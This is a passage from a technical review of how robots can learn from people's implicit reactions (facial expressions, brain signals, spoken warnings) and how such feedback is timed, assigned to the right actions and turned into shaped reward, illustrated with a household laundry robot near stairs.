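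Reward can also come from bodily signs of discomfort. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021), a survey of robots used by real people, describes two cases. Robovie II adjusted its distance, eye contact, speed and timing to reduce how much people shifted their bodies and how long they gazed at it. Brian 2.0 accompanied people in a memory game and measured their arousal with a heart-rate clip on the ear. It counted an action as successful if the player moved from a stressed to an unstressed state. Its designers first trained it on a simulated user built from ten people's data, then let it adapt to real players.

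Robovie's problem is fairly close to the laundry robot's, because both have to learn to move near people without upsetting them. But people fidget at a robot because they can feel that it is too close, and they show no discomfort about a staircase they haven't noticed.

### Facial expressions as feedback on an action

Facial expressions can also replace the "good" or "bad" button, so that a smile counts as approval of the last action and a frown as disapproval. In Broekens's 2007 experiment, as Li and colleagues describe it, a robot received a fixed number for each of a person's real facial expressions and added it to the task reward, as F in R′ = R + F. It learned significantly faster than a robot without this extra reward. The person had to wear nine stickers on their face to help the software recognise the expressions.

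DQN-TAMER (2018) builds on TAMER, a method in which a learner uses a person's earlier button presses to predict their approval, then chooses the actions with the highest predicted approval. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that DQN-TAMER took its feedback from a ready-made emotion recogniser and a fixed table that turned each emotion into a value. The people in that experiment knew they were supposed to teach with their faces. A fixed table is easy to build, but it gives every smile the same value, whether the smile expresses satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration.

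Li and colleagues instead had a program learn what trainers' facial expressions meant. At the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained a character in Infinite Mario, a version of the Mario game, by pressing keys to mark its behaviour as good or bad. A camera recorded their faces. The researchers told some visitors that their expressions would also train the character. To create competition, they also had some characters report how their performance compared with that of other people's characters.

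In fact only the key presses trained the character, because reading faces accurately in real time in a busy museum was too difficult. Afterwards, the researchers used data from 498 people to train a neural network to predict the key presses from the faces. The predictions were more accurate for visitors who believed that their faces counted, because they exaggerated their expressions, and competition made the predictions more accurate still. A simulated character could then learn from the predicted feedback alone, but no character learned from a visitor's face while the visitor was watching it.

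People who give feedback by pressing keys tend to do so often at first and then only rarely, which is one reason researchers tried using facial expressions. Asking people to exaggerate their expressions does not fully solve this, because keeping that up also takes effort. Exaggerated expressions are still explicit feedback, and someone startled by a robot at the stairs has not agreed to exaggerate theirs for its camera.

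### Learning from reactions that nobody meant as feedback

EMPATHIC, a method developed by Cui and colleagues, uses the reactions that people have anyway. In the first stage, people watch a robot or a simulated agent whose reward is known, and a program learns which reactions go with which rewards. In the second, the program uses the reactions of people observing a task to infer its reward. It maps facial movements directly to reward, without identifying an emotion first.

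For the first stage, 17 people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. It followed a predefined, deliberately imperfect route. The observers' pay rose and fell with its score, so they had a reason to care. They knew only that the researchers were recording their reactions, and nobody asked them to teach the taxi.

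Before training a program, the six researchers tried the task themselves. They watched each observer's face beside a version of the game that hid the objects' identities, and tried to rank the three objects from best to worst. They scored their rankings by Kendall's τ (tau), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for guesses, and their mean was only 0.21. One researcher reached 0.57, the only result clearly better than chance after correction for the number of people tested. Faces evidently carry some information about a robot's successes and mistakes, but most people can't read it reliably even when concentrating.

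The program tracked facial muscle movements and head motion in the video. For each event, it gave a probability for each of the three rewards, using a time window that extended beyond the event because some reactions come late. On new episodes from people in its training data, its rankings were significantly better than guessing.

In a live test that followed, the taxi learned while ten new people watched. At first it treated every possible ranking of the objects as equally likely. After each event, it multiplied the probability of each ranking by the probability that the observer's reaction fitted it, then rescaled the results to add up to 1.

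Suppose the taxi hits a parked car, the observer frowns, and the program gives a 50% chance that the reward was the worst of the three, 30% that it was the middle one and 20% that it was the best. Parked cars come last in two of the six possible rankings, and the combined probability of those two rises from one third to one half. The taxi then drives as though the most likely ranking were true, and more reactions can strengthen or reverse that belief.

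With nine of the ten people, the taxi earned more than one driving randomly. With seven, it ended the session assigning the highest probability to rankings that lead to the best driving. Cui and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary, and each person watched only one episode. Still, this experiment comes closest of these to what the Hamburg group wanted, because strangers' spontaneous reactions changed a learner's estimate of its reward while it acted. However, the learner was a drawing of a bus on a screen and had only three kinds of object to evaluate.

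The researchers also tried the program on a physical robot arm that sorted cans into a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original 17 people watched the arm perform predetermined movements, some of which put the wrong object in the bin. The program scored each movement by how positive the observers' reactions looked, but the arm did not learn from these scores. Averaged over observers, the scores ranked eight movements in an order that agreed fairly well with the true ranking (τ = 0.70). This suggests that a program trained on reactions to one task can recognise another robot's errors, at least if it can pool the reactions of several people.

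Everyone in these tests sat in a quiet room, focused on the robot, and usually had money at stake. At home, people watch television or cook, so even a clear frown may have nothing to do with the robot.

### Brain responses to a robot's errors

Brain signals can reveal reactions that don't show on a person's face. When a person notices an error, including someone else's, the brain produces an error-related potential, a brief change in voltage that electrodes on the scalp can detect. It is involuntary, so the person does not have to decide to give feedback. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used this signal to reward a simulated robot arm.

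The researchers used existing recordings of 12 people watching a real robot that sometimes behaved unexpectedly. A small neural network learned to label two-second segments of these recordings as responses to an error or to a correct action. To test whether it worked on new people, the researchers trained it on 11 people at a time and tested it on the twelfth. It was right between 70% and 90% of the time for most people, but barely better than guessing for a few.

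The network outputs a probability p that a segment contains an error-related potential, and the reward is simply

r = 1 − p

If the network estimates a 90% probability that the person perceived an error, the robot receives a reward of 0.1, and if the estimate is 10%, it receives 0.9. Earlier systems mostly treated the signal as present or absent, whereas this formula preserves the network's uncertainty. But because the reward is never negative, an arm that stood still might receive close to 1 at every step, since an observer would see no obvious mistake. The task reward therefore still has to favour moving over standing still.

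Kim and colleagues combined this signal with rewards for completing the task and penalties for collisions. The simulated arm had to pick up a can and carry it to a target past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and a loaf of bread. They compared it with two arms that received no brain signals. One learned from "sparse" reward, which consisted only of the points for success and collisions. The other learned from "dense" reward, which added points for staying close to an ideal path that the researchers had defined. The success rates, as a share of test attempts, were as follows:

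| Training steps | Sparse reward | Brain signal | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50,000 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 50,000 to 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 to 150,000 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Brain signals let the arm succeed about two times in five at a task it had been unable to learn. Kim and colleagues call this comparable to dense reward, which is generous, since the success rate was more than a quarter lower. The results also varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.39 for brain signals and 0.45 for dense reward, about as large as the averages. Of the three weights the researchers tried for the brain signal, the highest worked best. They did not report collisions separately, although these matter most for safety.

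Nobody watched the simulated arm as it learned, because the program replayed brain signals recorded earlier from people watching a different robot do different things. The program therefore had to select a recording to play after each of the arm's actions. Kim and colleagues write that a buffer fed "time-aligned epochs" (the two-second segments) to the network, but they do not explain how the program matched a segment to what the arm had just done. Kim's master's thesis on the same experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), does not explain this either.

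The missing rule affects what the result means. If the program had picked segments at random, the reward would have carried no information about the arm's actions, and the large improvement would be hard to explain. The simulation probably used a rule to decide when the arm had made an error, then played a matching segment. If so, the programmers judged the arm's behaviour, and the recordings added realistic noise. The experiment would then test whether an arm can learn from an error detector that is often wrong, but not whether people's brains respond usefully to this arm or whether it learned to keep the distance from obstacles that people prefer.

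The robustness to noise is still a useful finding, and averaging helps to explain it. Suppose a detector is right 80% of the time and gives a reward of 0 for an apparent error and 1 otherwise. A bad action then earns 0.2 on average and a good one 0.8. Any single reward may be wrong, but over thousands of steps the difference becomes obvious. However, the robot may get only one chance to learn from a warning about the stairs, and a detector of this quality would miss one in five such warnings.

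## Linking a reaction to the behaviour that caused it

Even when the robot correctly labels a shout as a warning, it still has to work out which of its actions the shout was about, a problem known as credit assignment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward may result from an action taken long before. An attentive person makes the problem easier by judging an action soon after seeing it, with its likely consequences in mind. But people also react late, and much of what they react to is unrelated to the robot.

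### Penalties that arrive late

Assume that a person takes 1 second to notice a danger and start speaking. The anger recogniser EmoRL then needs, on average, 57% of a 6-second utterance to decide. The total delay is

1 + 0.57 × 6 ≈ 4.4 seconds

A robot moving at 0.5 metres a second travels 2.2 metres during a 4.4-second delay. If its program adds the penalty to the reward for whatever the robot is doing when the label arrives, it penalises the wrong state.

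A delayed penalty may do little harm if the robot is still heading for the stairs, because Q-learning gradually passes the loss back to the actions that led there. But if the robot detects the drop after three seconds and turns away before the penalty arrives, the penalty applies to the turn, and the robot learns to avoid the action that prevented a fall.

A half-second "stop!" would reduce the delay to about 1.5 seconds, or 75 centimetres of travel. For longer utterances, the robot can remove most of the delay by recording when the speech began. Once it has a label, it can count back from the start of the speech through a log of its recent states and actions. This removes the recogniser's 3.4 seconds and leaves only the person's reaction time, which is unknown to the robot and varies each time.

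### Spreading a signal over recent actions

TAMER, the method that learns to predict a person's approval, allows for this uncertainty by dividing each signal among several recent actions. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, start from a curve f(x) that describes how likely a person is to respond after a delay of x seconds. They set it to zero below 0.2 seconds, on the assumption that nobody can respond faster. Each recent time step then receives a share of the credit:

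cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

Here, step i began a time tᵢ before the signal and ended a time tᵢ₋₁ before it. The integral is the area under the curve between those two times, which is the probability that the person was responding to that step. These probabilities add up to 1 across all the steps.

Knox and Stone used this rule in Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one of them. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge a single action. For this task, they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If someone presses the "bad" key just as a step ends, the shares are as follows:

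| Time before the key press | Overlap with the 200–600 ms window | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0–150 ms | none | 0 |
| 150–300 ms | 100 ms | 0.25 |
| 300–450 ms | 150 ms | 0.375 |
| 450–600 ms | 150 ms | 0.375 |

The most recent action gets no blame, because the person could not have responded to it yet. If the key press counts as −1 and the steps have nothing in common, TAMER lowers its predictions of approval for the other three steps in proportion to their shares. Li and colleagues explain that when several key presses apply to the same step, TAMER adds up their shares.

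The rule assumes that each signal is about a single action. Knox and Stone accept that this will sometimes be wrong, but expect little harm because the credit is spread over several actions anyway. Spreading it also puts some of the blame on actions that weren't at fault. This tends to matter less over many signals, because the bad action is blamed repeatedly while the actions around it vary. After a single warning about the stairs, the robot can't tell the bad action from those around it, though they probably all took it towards the stairs.

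Nineteen people trained cars in Mountain Car. On average, their cars reached the goal sooner over the first five attempts than a car that learned from the task reward with settings tuned for 20 attempts. After that, they performed about equally well. The experiment had no TAMER car without the credit rule, so it doesn't show how much the rule contributed.

The delays would need to be measured again for warnings. Knox and Stone's trainers were watching a screen with their fingers near two keys, whereas someone at home may have to look up from a book, understand what the robot is doing and find words. Suppose people start speaking between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the action that alarms them, and the robot acts every half second. Counting back from the start of the speech, the latest step gets none of the penalty and the two before it get half each. A penalty of −10 therefore puts −5 on each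 of those two steps, which together cover half a metre of the robot's path.

A response curve doesn't help if the person discovers the problem much later. Someone who comes home to find wet laundry at the bottom of the stairs may shout at a robot that is now charging in the kitchen. Knox and Stone leave cases of hidden behaviour or delayed results to future work.

### Warnings about what comes next

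TAMER's credit rule links a person's reaction only to past behaviour, but a warning is often about something that has not happened yet. Najar and Chetouani distinguish feedback, which concerns past actions, from guidance, which concerns future ones. "Stop!" at the top of the stairs can be both, since the person objects to the robot's approach and wants to prevent its next move. "Don't take that downstairs", said as the robot picks up the basket, is only guidance. A program that treated it as feedback would penalise the robot for picking up the basket.

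People do use reward this way, even when the instructions describe it as feedback. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, describes the Sophie's Kitchen experiment, in which the researchers asked 18 people with widely varying experience of machine learning to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie learned by Q-learning and had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Participants used a mouse to send rewards between −1 and +1 whenever they liked, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about it. They could not tell Sophie what to do. The researchers paid them between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could then bake alone.

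For eight of the 18 participants, fewer than half of the object rewards were about the object Sophie had just used, so these people weren't using them only as feedback. The clearest evidence that people were also telling Sophie what to do is that 15 participants gave a positive reward to the empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie faced the shelf, which could only mean "use this next". Many said in interviews that they had tried to point Sophie to an object, and some added that it didn't seem to work.

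Clicking on an object to suggest using it could not have worked, because the program ignored the choice of object and treated every reward as a judgement of the kitchen's current state. Someone who clicked on the bowl to suggest using it might have rewarded Sophie for having just put down the spoon. All but one of the participants still taught the task successfully, but Sophie could start again after every mistake, and the only other penalty for putting the eggs in the oven was a reward of −1.

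Thomaz and colleagues responded by planning separate channels for the different things people wanted to express. The left mouse button would still send feedback. The right one would draw Sophie's attention to an object, and the program would try to choose an action involving it. People would also be able to encourage Sophie without judging a particular action. After negative feedback, Sophie would undo its last action where possible, for example by putting down what it had just picked up. It would also look back and forth between objects when it was unsure which to use, so people could see when it needed help.

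In a paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) report a second user study, in which Sophie also accepted guidance. This significantly improved several measures of learning, which supports giving guidance its own channel, at least in a simulated kitchen. People in the simulation used different mouse buttons for guidance and feedback, but a household robot would have to tell the two apart by a person's words. If the robot looked towards the stairs before setting off, it could also draw the warning early and make it clearer what the warning is about.

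The Hamburg plan to store warnings in the learner's memory has a further difficulty when a warning succeeds. If the robot stops in time, it never takes the step over the edge, so its memory holds only the approach, most of which may have been harmless. If the robot plans its route in advance, the program could assign part of the penalty to the next planned step, but it would have to infer that this was the step the person feared.

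### Reactions to something else

Perfect timing would not help if the person was reacting to something other than the robot. In *Is It Me or the Robot?*, Jirak, Aoki and colleagues (2022) tried to separate reactions to a robot from reactions to a task. They recruited 45 people for a demanding five-minute computer exercise originally developed by NASA. Participants had to use a joystick to keep a moving object inside a square, press keys when lights changed colour and change a radio frequency when a voice told them to.

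Fifteen people did the exercise without a robot. Another 15 sat near an iCub, the type of humanoid robot used in the EmoRL experiment, which gave flat instructions such as "Press key F1" and made movements without any social meaning. The iCub greeted the last 15, smiled and said "please" and "thank you". Software estimated valence and arousal from each person's face and tracked the movements of individual facial muscles. The researchers discarded four people's recordings because images were damaged.

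People without a robot stayed mostly near neutral. The mechanical robot's group varied most, with both pleasant and unpleasant expressions, while the sociable robot's group was generally more positive. Jirak and colleagues conclude that the robot's behaviour influenced people's emotions. This is plausible, but their statistics probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. They report p-values of 0 from groups of 13 or 14 people, which suggests that the tests counted every video frame as a separate observation, so a ten-second smile would count 160 times.

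Explaining any particular expression is harder. Many facial changes came when a new task began, including in the group without a robot. Positive expressions lasted longer with the sociable robot, but that robot also spoke just after a task began. A smile at that moment could express relief at having pressed the right key or pleasure at being thanked. Personality mattered too, as every group included both expressive and calm people.

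Checking where people were looking would not have been enough either. Their gaze moved little, and mostly when a new task began, even in the groups where the robot seemed to affect their mood. A program that counted only the expressions people made while looking at the robot would have missed most of this effect. At home, it would also attribute a frown to the robot if someone glanced at it while thinking about an unpaid bill.

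Some apparent reactions came from the software. It sometimes lost track of faces when people looked down, and it never detected anyone sucking in their lips, although the researchers could see some participants doing so on video. When the researchers darkened the images, the estimated valence rose, although the faces had not changed. A robot that learned from these estimates might therefore receive a higher reward in a dim hallway, even if people reacted to it in the same way.

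Jirak and colleagues could compare whole groups with and without a robot, but a household robot has to explain one person's frown with no record of whether that person would have frowned in its absence. It could gather some evidence by varying when it performs harmless actions and checking whether the timing of the frowns changes too. It could not safely test dangerous actions this way, so it would have to rely on words that identify the problem, such as "the stairs!".

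### What silence means

Silence may mean that the person approves, is not paying attention or has left the house. TAMER does not update its predictions without feedback. Knox and Stone explain that the trainer might be distracted, or might have stopped giving feedback because the agent already behaves well enough.

Silence can also mean disapproval. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, give the example of a trainer who wants a robot to come to her and rewards only the actions that bring it closer, so her silence means it is going the wrong way. When someone speaks up only to warn, silence is closer to approval. Li and colleagues describe a method by Loftin and colleagues that accounts for the trainer's strategy and also learns from the absence of feedback. It learned faster than methods that treated feedback as a number. Another method they describe,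 by MacGlashan and colleagues, assumes that people stop praising a correct action once the agent performs it reliably, in which case silence after a long run of praise would be a good sign.

Even attentive teachers are often silent. In the first Sophie experiment, participants had nothing to do but teach, yet they gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, so at least 23% of actions received none. About 70% of their rewards were positive, and most people already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing well. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage Sophie, or may have given up on negative rewards because Sophie showed no immediate response to them. Owners could likewise stop warning a household robot that doesn't visibly react, and the robot could then treat their silence as approval.

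The robot can learn more from silence if it knows that someone is watching. Suppose that 10% of its unfamiliar actions are dangerous, that a watching person objects to 90% of those and never to a safe one, and that somebody is watching 20% of the time. If the robot can't tell whether anyone is watching, silence lowers the probability that an action was dangerous only from 10% to about 8.4%. If it knows that someone is watching, silence lowers the probability to about 1.1%. A camera can help by detecting whether a person is in the room, but someone facing the robot may still not be paying attention to it.

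When nobody gives a warning, the added reward F is zero, so a robot that keeps learning from the task reward can undo what the person taught. In the earlier staircase example, one shout lowered the value of "forward" from 5 to 0.2, while "turn left" was worth 3. Suppose the robot later tries "forward" at random with nobody at home and happens not to fall. With the same learning rate and reward as before, the value rises to 2.8, and after a second lucky attempt it reaches 4.1. The robot now prefers "forward" again, even though the person never withdrew the warning. TAMER avoids this problem because it stores its prediction of the person's judgement and keeps using it when they are away.

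## Turning a warning into a change of reward

Once the robot has recognised a warning and identified which of its steps prompted it, it still needs a value for F, the term it adds to the task reward. The easiest solution is a table that gives each word a fixed value. A group at a Mexican research institute tried this in 2010, with a person talking to a robot while it learned. Their experiment is probably the closest precedent for the Hamburg proposal, although it used the speaker's words and not their emotion.

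### A robot trained by voice

In *Dynamic Reward Shaping* (2010), Tenorio-Gonzalez, Morales and Villaseñor-Pineda taught a simulated Pioneer, a small wheeled robot, by speaking to it in Spanish. Speech-recognition software picked out words of praise and criticism, and each word had a value between +50 and −50. The program added this value (F) to the task reward (R), as in R′ = R + F.

The robot learned with SARSA(λ), a version of the SARSA algorithm that corrects several past actions at once. Whenever the robot takes an action, the program gives that action a trace of 1, and at every later step it multiplies the trace by γλ. The update is

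Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α δ e(s, a)

Here δ (delta) is the error (the new estimate minus the old one), e(s, a) is the trace, and λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With γ at 0.9 and λ at 0.8, the trace is multiplied by 0.72 at each step. A word worth −50 then has its full effect on the latest action and about 37% of that effect on the action three steps earlier. This helps when the word comes late, but the latest action is still penalised most, even though it may not have prompted the warning.

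The person could also give the robot commands, so Najar and Chetouani's survey lists the experiment under both reward shaping, for the praise and criticism, and decision biasing, where advice directly influences which action the robot takes.

The robot learned four tasks, three times each. With the task reward alone, it needed an average of 92.5 minutes. Spoken feedback reduced this to 24.1 minutes, and to 17.1 when someone had first talked the robot through the task. The gain is large given that the software made errors on about 20% of what it heard. The extra benefit of the guided runs is consistent with a follow-up, *Human Interaction for Effective Reinforcement Learning*, in which León, Tenorio and Morales explain that initial demonstrations give the robot preferences about where to search.

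However, each average comes from only twelve simulated runs, and people could also give commands, so the altered reward may explain only part of the improvement. The experiment also measured how quickly the robot learned tasks that its reward already described. A household robot would often have to learn from a warning about a hazard that the designer left out, which is harder.

A program can convert tone of voice into a reward in the same way. Kim and Scassellati (2007), whose work Najar and Chetouani describe, trained a classifier to sort speech into two kinds of feedback by its prosody, then used its output as a numerical reward while a learner practised a task. Their system links voice to reward, which the Hamburg papers did not do, but it uses deliberate feedback rather than a startled shout.

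Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues argue that their robot will still converge on the right behaviour if some of the feedback is wrong. Their argument holds only if the feedback is right on average and behaves like a potential, which is a score for each state. The robot then gains reward when the score rises and loses it again when the score falls.

Being right on average is a fairly mild requirement, since a word worth +50 that came out as −50 one time in five would still average +30. Behaving like a potential is much more demanding, because even feedback that is right every time can fail to do so.

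### Praise for going in circles

In the best-known failure, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to teach a simulated cyclist to reach a goal by rewarding it for riding towards the goal, but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016). It collected reward on the half of each circle that faced the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

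Klassen reduces the problem to a line of four positions with the goal after the last one. Every move has a reward of −1, except the final move to the goal, which has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each of the other moves towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so the bicycle gains 1 every time it goes forward and back. Riding straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106, but without discounting, the total reward for going back and forth grows without limit.

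Each reward in this example is sensible on its own, because the rider should move towards the goal. A person who praised the rider for each correct move would create the same loop, and people tend to teach this way.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, compared two kinds of learner that a teacher might have in mind. One tries to collect as much reward as possible, as Q-learning does. The other treats each reward or punishment as a comment on the action it just performed. People trained a virtual animal, giving feedback on isolated actions in one experiment and throughout the animal's learning in another. In both experiments, their feedback fitted the second kind of learner better. The title of a later paper by the group gives its conclusion: *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*.

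A teacher who uses praise as a comment has no reason to check whether the praise and criticism cancel out around a loop. Suppose the laundry robot approaches the stairs and then turns back. Each of the two moves costs 1. The person warns it on half of its approaches, at −5 each time, and says "good!" whenever it turns back, at +5. On average, one round trip earns

−2 − 2.5 + 5 = +0.5

so the robot can profit from approaching the stairs and turning back all day. The person said nothing wrong at any point. If the person only ever gave warnings, this particular loop would not pay, because every term would be negative.

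One remedy is to stop the feedback from accumulating. Najar and Chetouani describe early work by Dorigo and Colombetti, who set the discount factor γ to zero so that the learner considered only the feedback on its next action. This suits how Ho and colleagues found that people teach. But a robot with γ at zero would also ignore a delivery ten steps away, so the program has to keep the person's judgements separate from the values it learns from the task reward, as TAMER does. The alternative is to combine the feedback with the task reward and restrict the form of F.

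### Extra reward that leaves the best policy alone

Write Φ(s) for the potential of state s, where Φ is the Greek letter phi. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that extra reward does not change the best policy if it has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot receives the discounted potential of the state it enters, minus the potential of the state it leaves. To see why this is safe, follow a robot for three steps, from s₀ to s₃, and add up the extra reward with the usual discounting:

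[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of s₁ is added when the robot arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. The same happens for s₂ and for every intermediate state on a longer path, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left.

If the task has an end, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, which removes the first term. If the task goes on forever, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and removes it instead, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The extra reward therefore adds up to −Φ(s₀) in both cases. This amount depends on where the robot started but not on what it did, so it cannot make one policy better than another. In terms of action values, the best achievable value of each action changes to

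Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action available in a state loses the same amount, so the best one remains the best.

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along Klassen's line, the bicycle still gains 3 extra points for each move forward, but it loses 3 extra points for each move back. It now loses 2 points in total by going forward and back again, as it did before the designer added any extra reward.

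Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that breaking the condition on the final state can change what the robot learns, and that a potential learned from data will not automatically satisfy the condition.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every task. A designer who knows more about the task has more freedom, since a small bonus may do no harm if the best policy is much better than the alternatives. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing all the reward changes that preserve the best policies.

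A good potential can save a lot of training. In one of the 1999 experiments summarised by Klassen, a learner had to cross a square grid, with a penalty of 1 per step. Its moves went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, which roughly estimates the total penalty for the remaining journey. Potentials of this kind substantially reduced learning time.

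Bahrpeyma also explains a result by Wiewiora (2003) that compares two Q-learning robots. One receives potential-based reward and starts with all its values at zero. The other receives only the task reward but starts with the value of every action in state s set to Φ(s). If they have the same experiences, their values always differ by exactly Φ(s), so they behave identically under the usual rules for choosing actions. A warning that gives the staircase a potential of −10 therefore has the same effect as starting the robot with a value of −10 for every action there, an estimate that later experience with the task reward can confirm or correct.

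### Two routes past the stairs

Suppose the laundry robot can choose between two routes and there is no discounting. Delivering the basket earns a reward of 20, and each step subtracts 1. The short route takes four steps and passes the edge of the stairs, while the safe route takes eight steps. The robot earns 20 − 4 = 16 on the short route and 20 − 8 = 12 on the safe one, so it takes the short route.

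A person now warns the robot about the edge. If the program stores the warning as a potential of −10 for the edge and 0 everywhere else, the robot loses 10 when it reaches the edge and regains 10 when it leaves, so the short route still earns 16. With γ at 0.9, the robot would lose 9 on entry and receive 10 one step later. Discounting reduces that 10 to 9, so the net effect would again be zero.

The result is even stranger if the robot falls, the fall ends the run, and the task reward does not account for falls. The final state must have a potential of zero, so the robot receives +10 for going over the edge. This reward only returns what the robot lost on arrival, so the robot has learned little about the danger from the potential.

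Compare a program that subtracts 10 for each pass along the edge and never gives it back:

| Added reward | Short route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 12 |
| Potential of −10 at the edge | 16 | 12 |
| Penalty of 10 on every pass | 6 | 12 |
| Penalty of 10 on 41% of passes | 11.9 | 12 |

Only the penalty changes the robot's choice, because potential-based shaping provably preserves the best policy, whatever the size of the potential. Learning to avoid the edge would change that policy, so potential-based shaping cannot teach the robot about a hazard that is missing from the task reward. A plain penalty can, but it can just as easily teach the robot to avoid a harmless hallway where the recogniser misclassified sound from the television as a warning.

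A potential is still useful if the designer has included the hazard in the task reward. Suppose the robot falls on 5% of its trips along the edge and a fall carries a penalty of 100. The short route now averages about 10, so the safe route is better, but the robot might have to fall a few times to learn this. A potential of −10 at the edge discourages it from using the edge from the start. If the edge later became harmless, perhaps because someone installed a gate, the robot could learn to use it again, whereas a permanent penalty would keep it on the long route.

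### How large the penalty should be

To make the robot take the safe route, the penalty must average more than 4 per pass, which is the difference between 16 and 12. The average is smaller than the penalty for a single warning, because not every pass leads to a warning that the robot recognises. Suppose that the person warns the robot on half of its passes and that it recognises 82.5% of these warnings, borrowing the accuracy of the anger recogniser EmoRL. A penalty of size P then averages

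0.5 × 0.825 × P = 0.4125P

This exceeds 4 only if P is greater than about 9.7. The minimum penalty depends on the person as well as the robot. If someone warned the robot on only one pass in ten, the penalty would have to be more than 48.

A penalty just above the minimum would work only in theory. With P at 10, the short route averages 11.9 and the safe route 12, and each pass along the edge brings a penalty of either 10 or nothing. If the robot simply averaged its results, it would need about 1,550 passes before the typical error in its average was as small as the difference between the routes. With P at 40, the difference would be 12.5, and two or three passes would be enough. The robot could fall on any of these passes, so safety is a good reason to make the penalty much larger than the minimum.

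False alarms are the reason for not making it enormous. Suppose that every step on either route carries a 2% chance of a false alarm. The safe route has twice as many steps, so it collects twice as many false penalties, an average of 0.16P compared with 0.08P on the short route. The robot prefers the safe route if

12 − 0.16P > 16 − 0.08P − 0.4125P

which means that P must be greater than about 12. There is now an upper limit too, because a robot that stays in its charger earns 0 and annoys nobody. Once P is above 75, even the safe route earns less than 0 on average, and the robot stops delivering laundry.

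At 2%, the designer can choose any penalty between 12 and 75. At 5%, the range shrinks to between about 19 and 30. Above roughly 6%, no penalty works, because any penalty large enough to keep the robot away from the stairs also keeps it in its charger. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general, so a better recogniser can make a workable penalty possible when simply raising the penalty would not help.

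Storing the warning can also help. Knox and Stone, as Najar and Chetouani describe, tried several ways of combining TAMER's prediction of a person's feedback, written Ĥ(s, a), with a task reward. One of them is

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + β Ĥ(s, a)

The weight β (beta) sets how much the prediction counts, and the designer reduces it over time. TAMER ignores silence, so if every warning about the edge is worth −10, the prediction there approaches −10 on every pass, even when the person says nothing or the recogniser misses the warning. With β at 1 and no false alarms, a penalty slightly above 4 would then be enough, instead of 9.7.

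But when β falls below 0.4, the penalty of 10 counts for less than 4 and the robot goes back to the short route. Shrinking β makes sense if the person is only helping the robot learn its task faster. If the person knows about a danger that the task reward leaves out, β has to stay large, but then any mistaken warnings in the robot's memory also keep their effect.

### Potentials that change during learning

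The 1999 proof assumes that the potential is fixed before learning starts, whereas warnings arrive while the robot is working. Bahrpeyma describes how Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the proof to potentials that change over time. If Φₖ is the potential at step k, the extra reward becomes

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

The terms still cancel, because the robot gives up the same potential on leaving a state that it received on entering. The program therefore has to keep track of the potential each state had when the robot entered it. Suppose the edge has a potential of 0 when the robot arrives, and a person's shout then changes it to −10. The formula subtracts the old value of 0 when the robot leaves, so the shout has no effect until the next pass. If the program mistakenly subtracts the new value, the robot receives 0 − (−10) = +10 for leaving the edge, and the shout rewards it for driving past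 the stairs.

A replay memory, like the one the Hamburg group planned to use, can also lead to this mistake because some of its steps were stored before the potential changed. Bahrpeyma warns that the cancellation fails if the program updates the potential of the state the robot entered but keeps the old value for the state it left. The program can recompute both values with the current potential, which gives each stored step a valid potential-based reward. The robot's learning target then changes whenever the potential does, and Bahrpeyma notes that the theorem does not cover how well the robot will learn under those conditions.

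Many warnings also object to an action and not to a place. Someone who shouts as the robot rolls towards the stairs may have no complaint about it turning round there. Wiewiora and colleagues (2003) allowed for this by giving a potential to each combination of state and action:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

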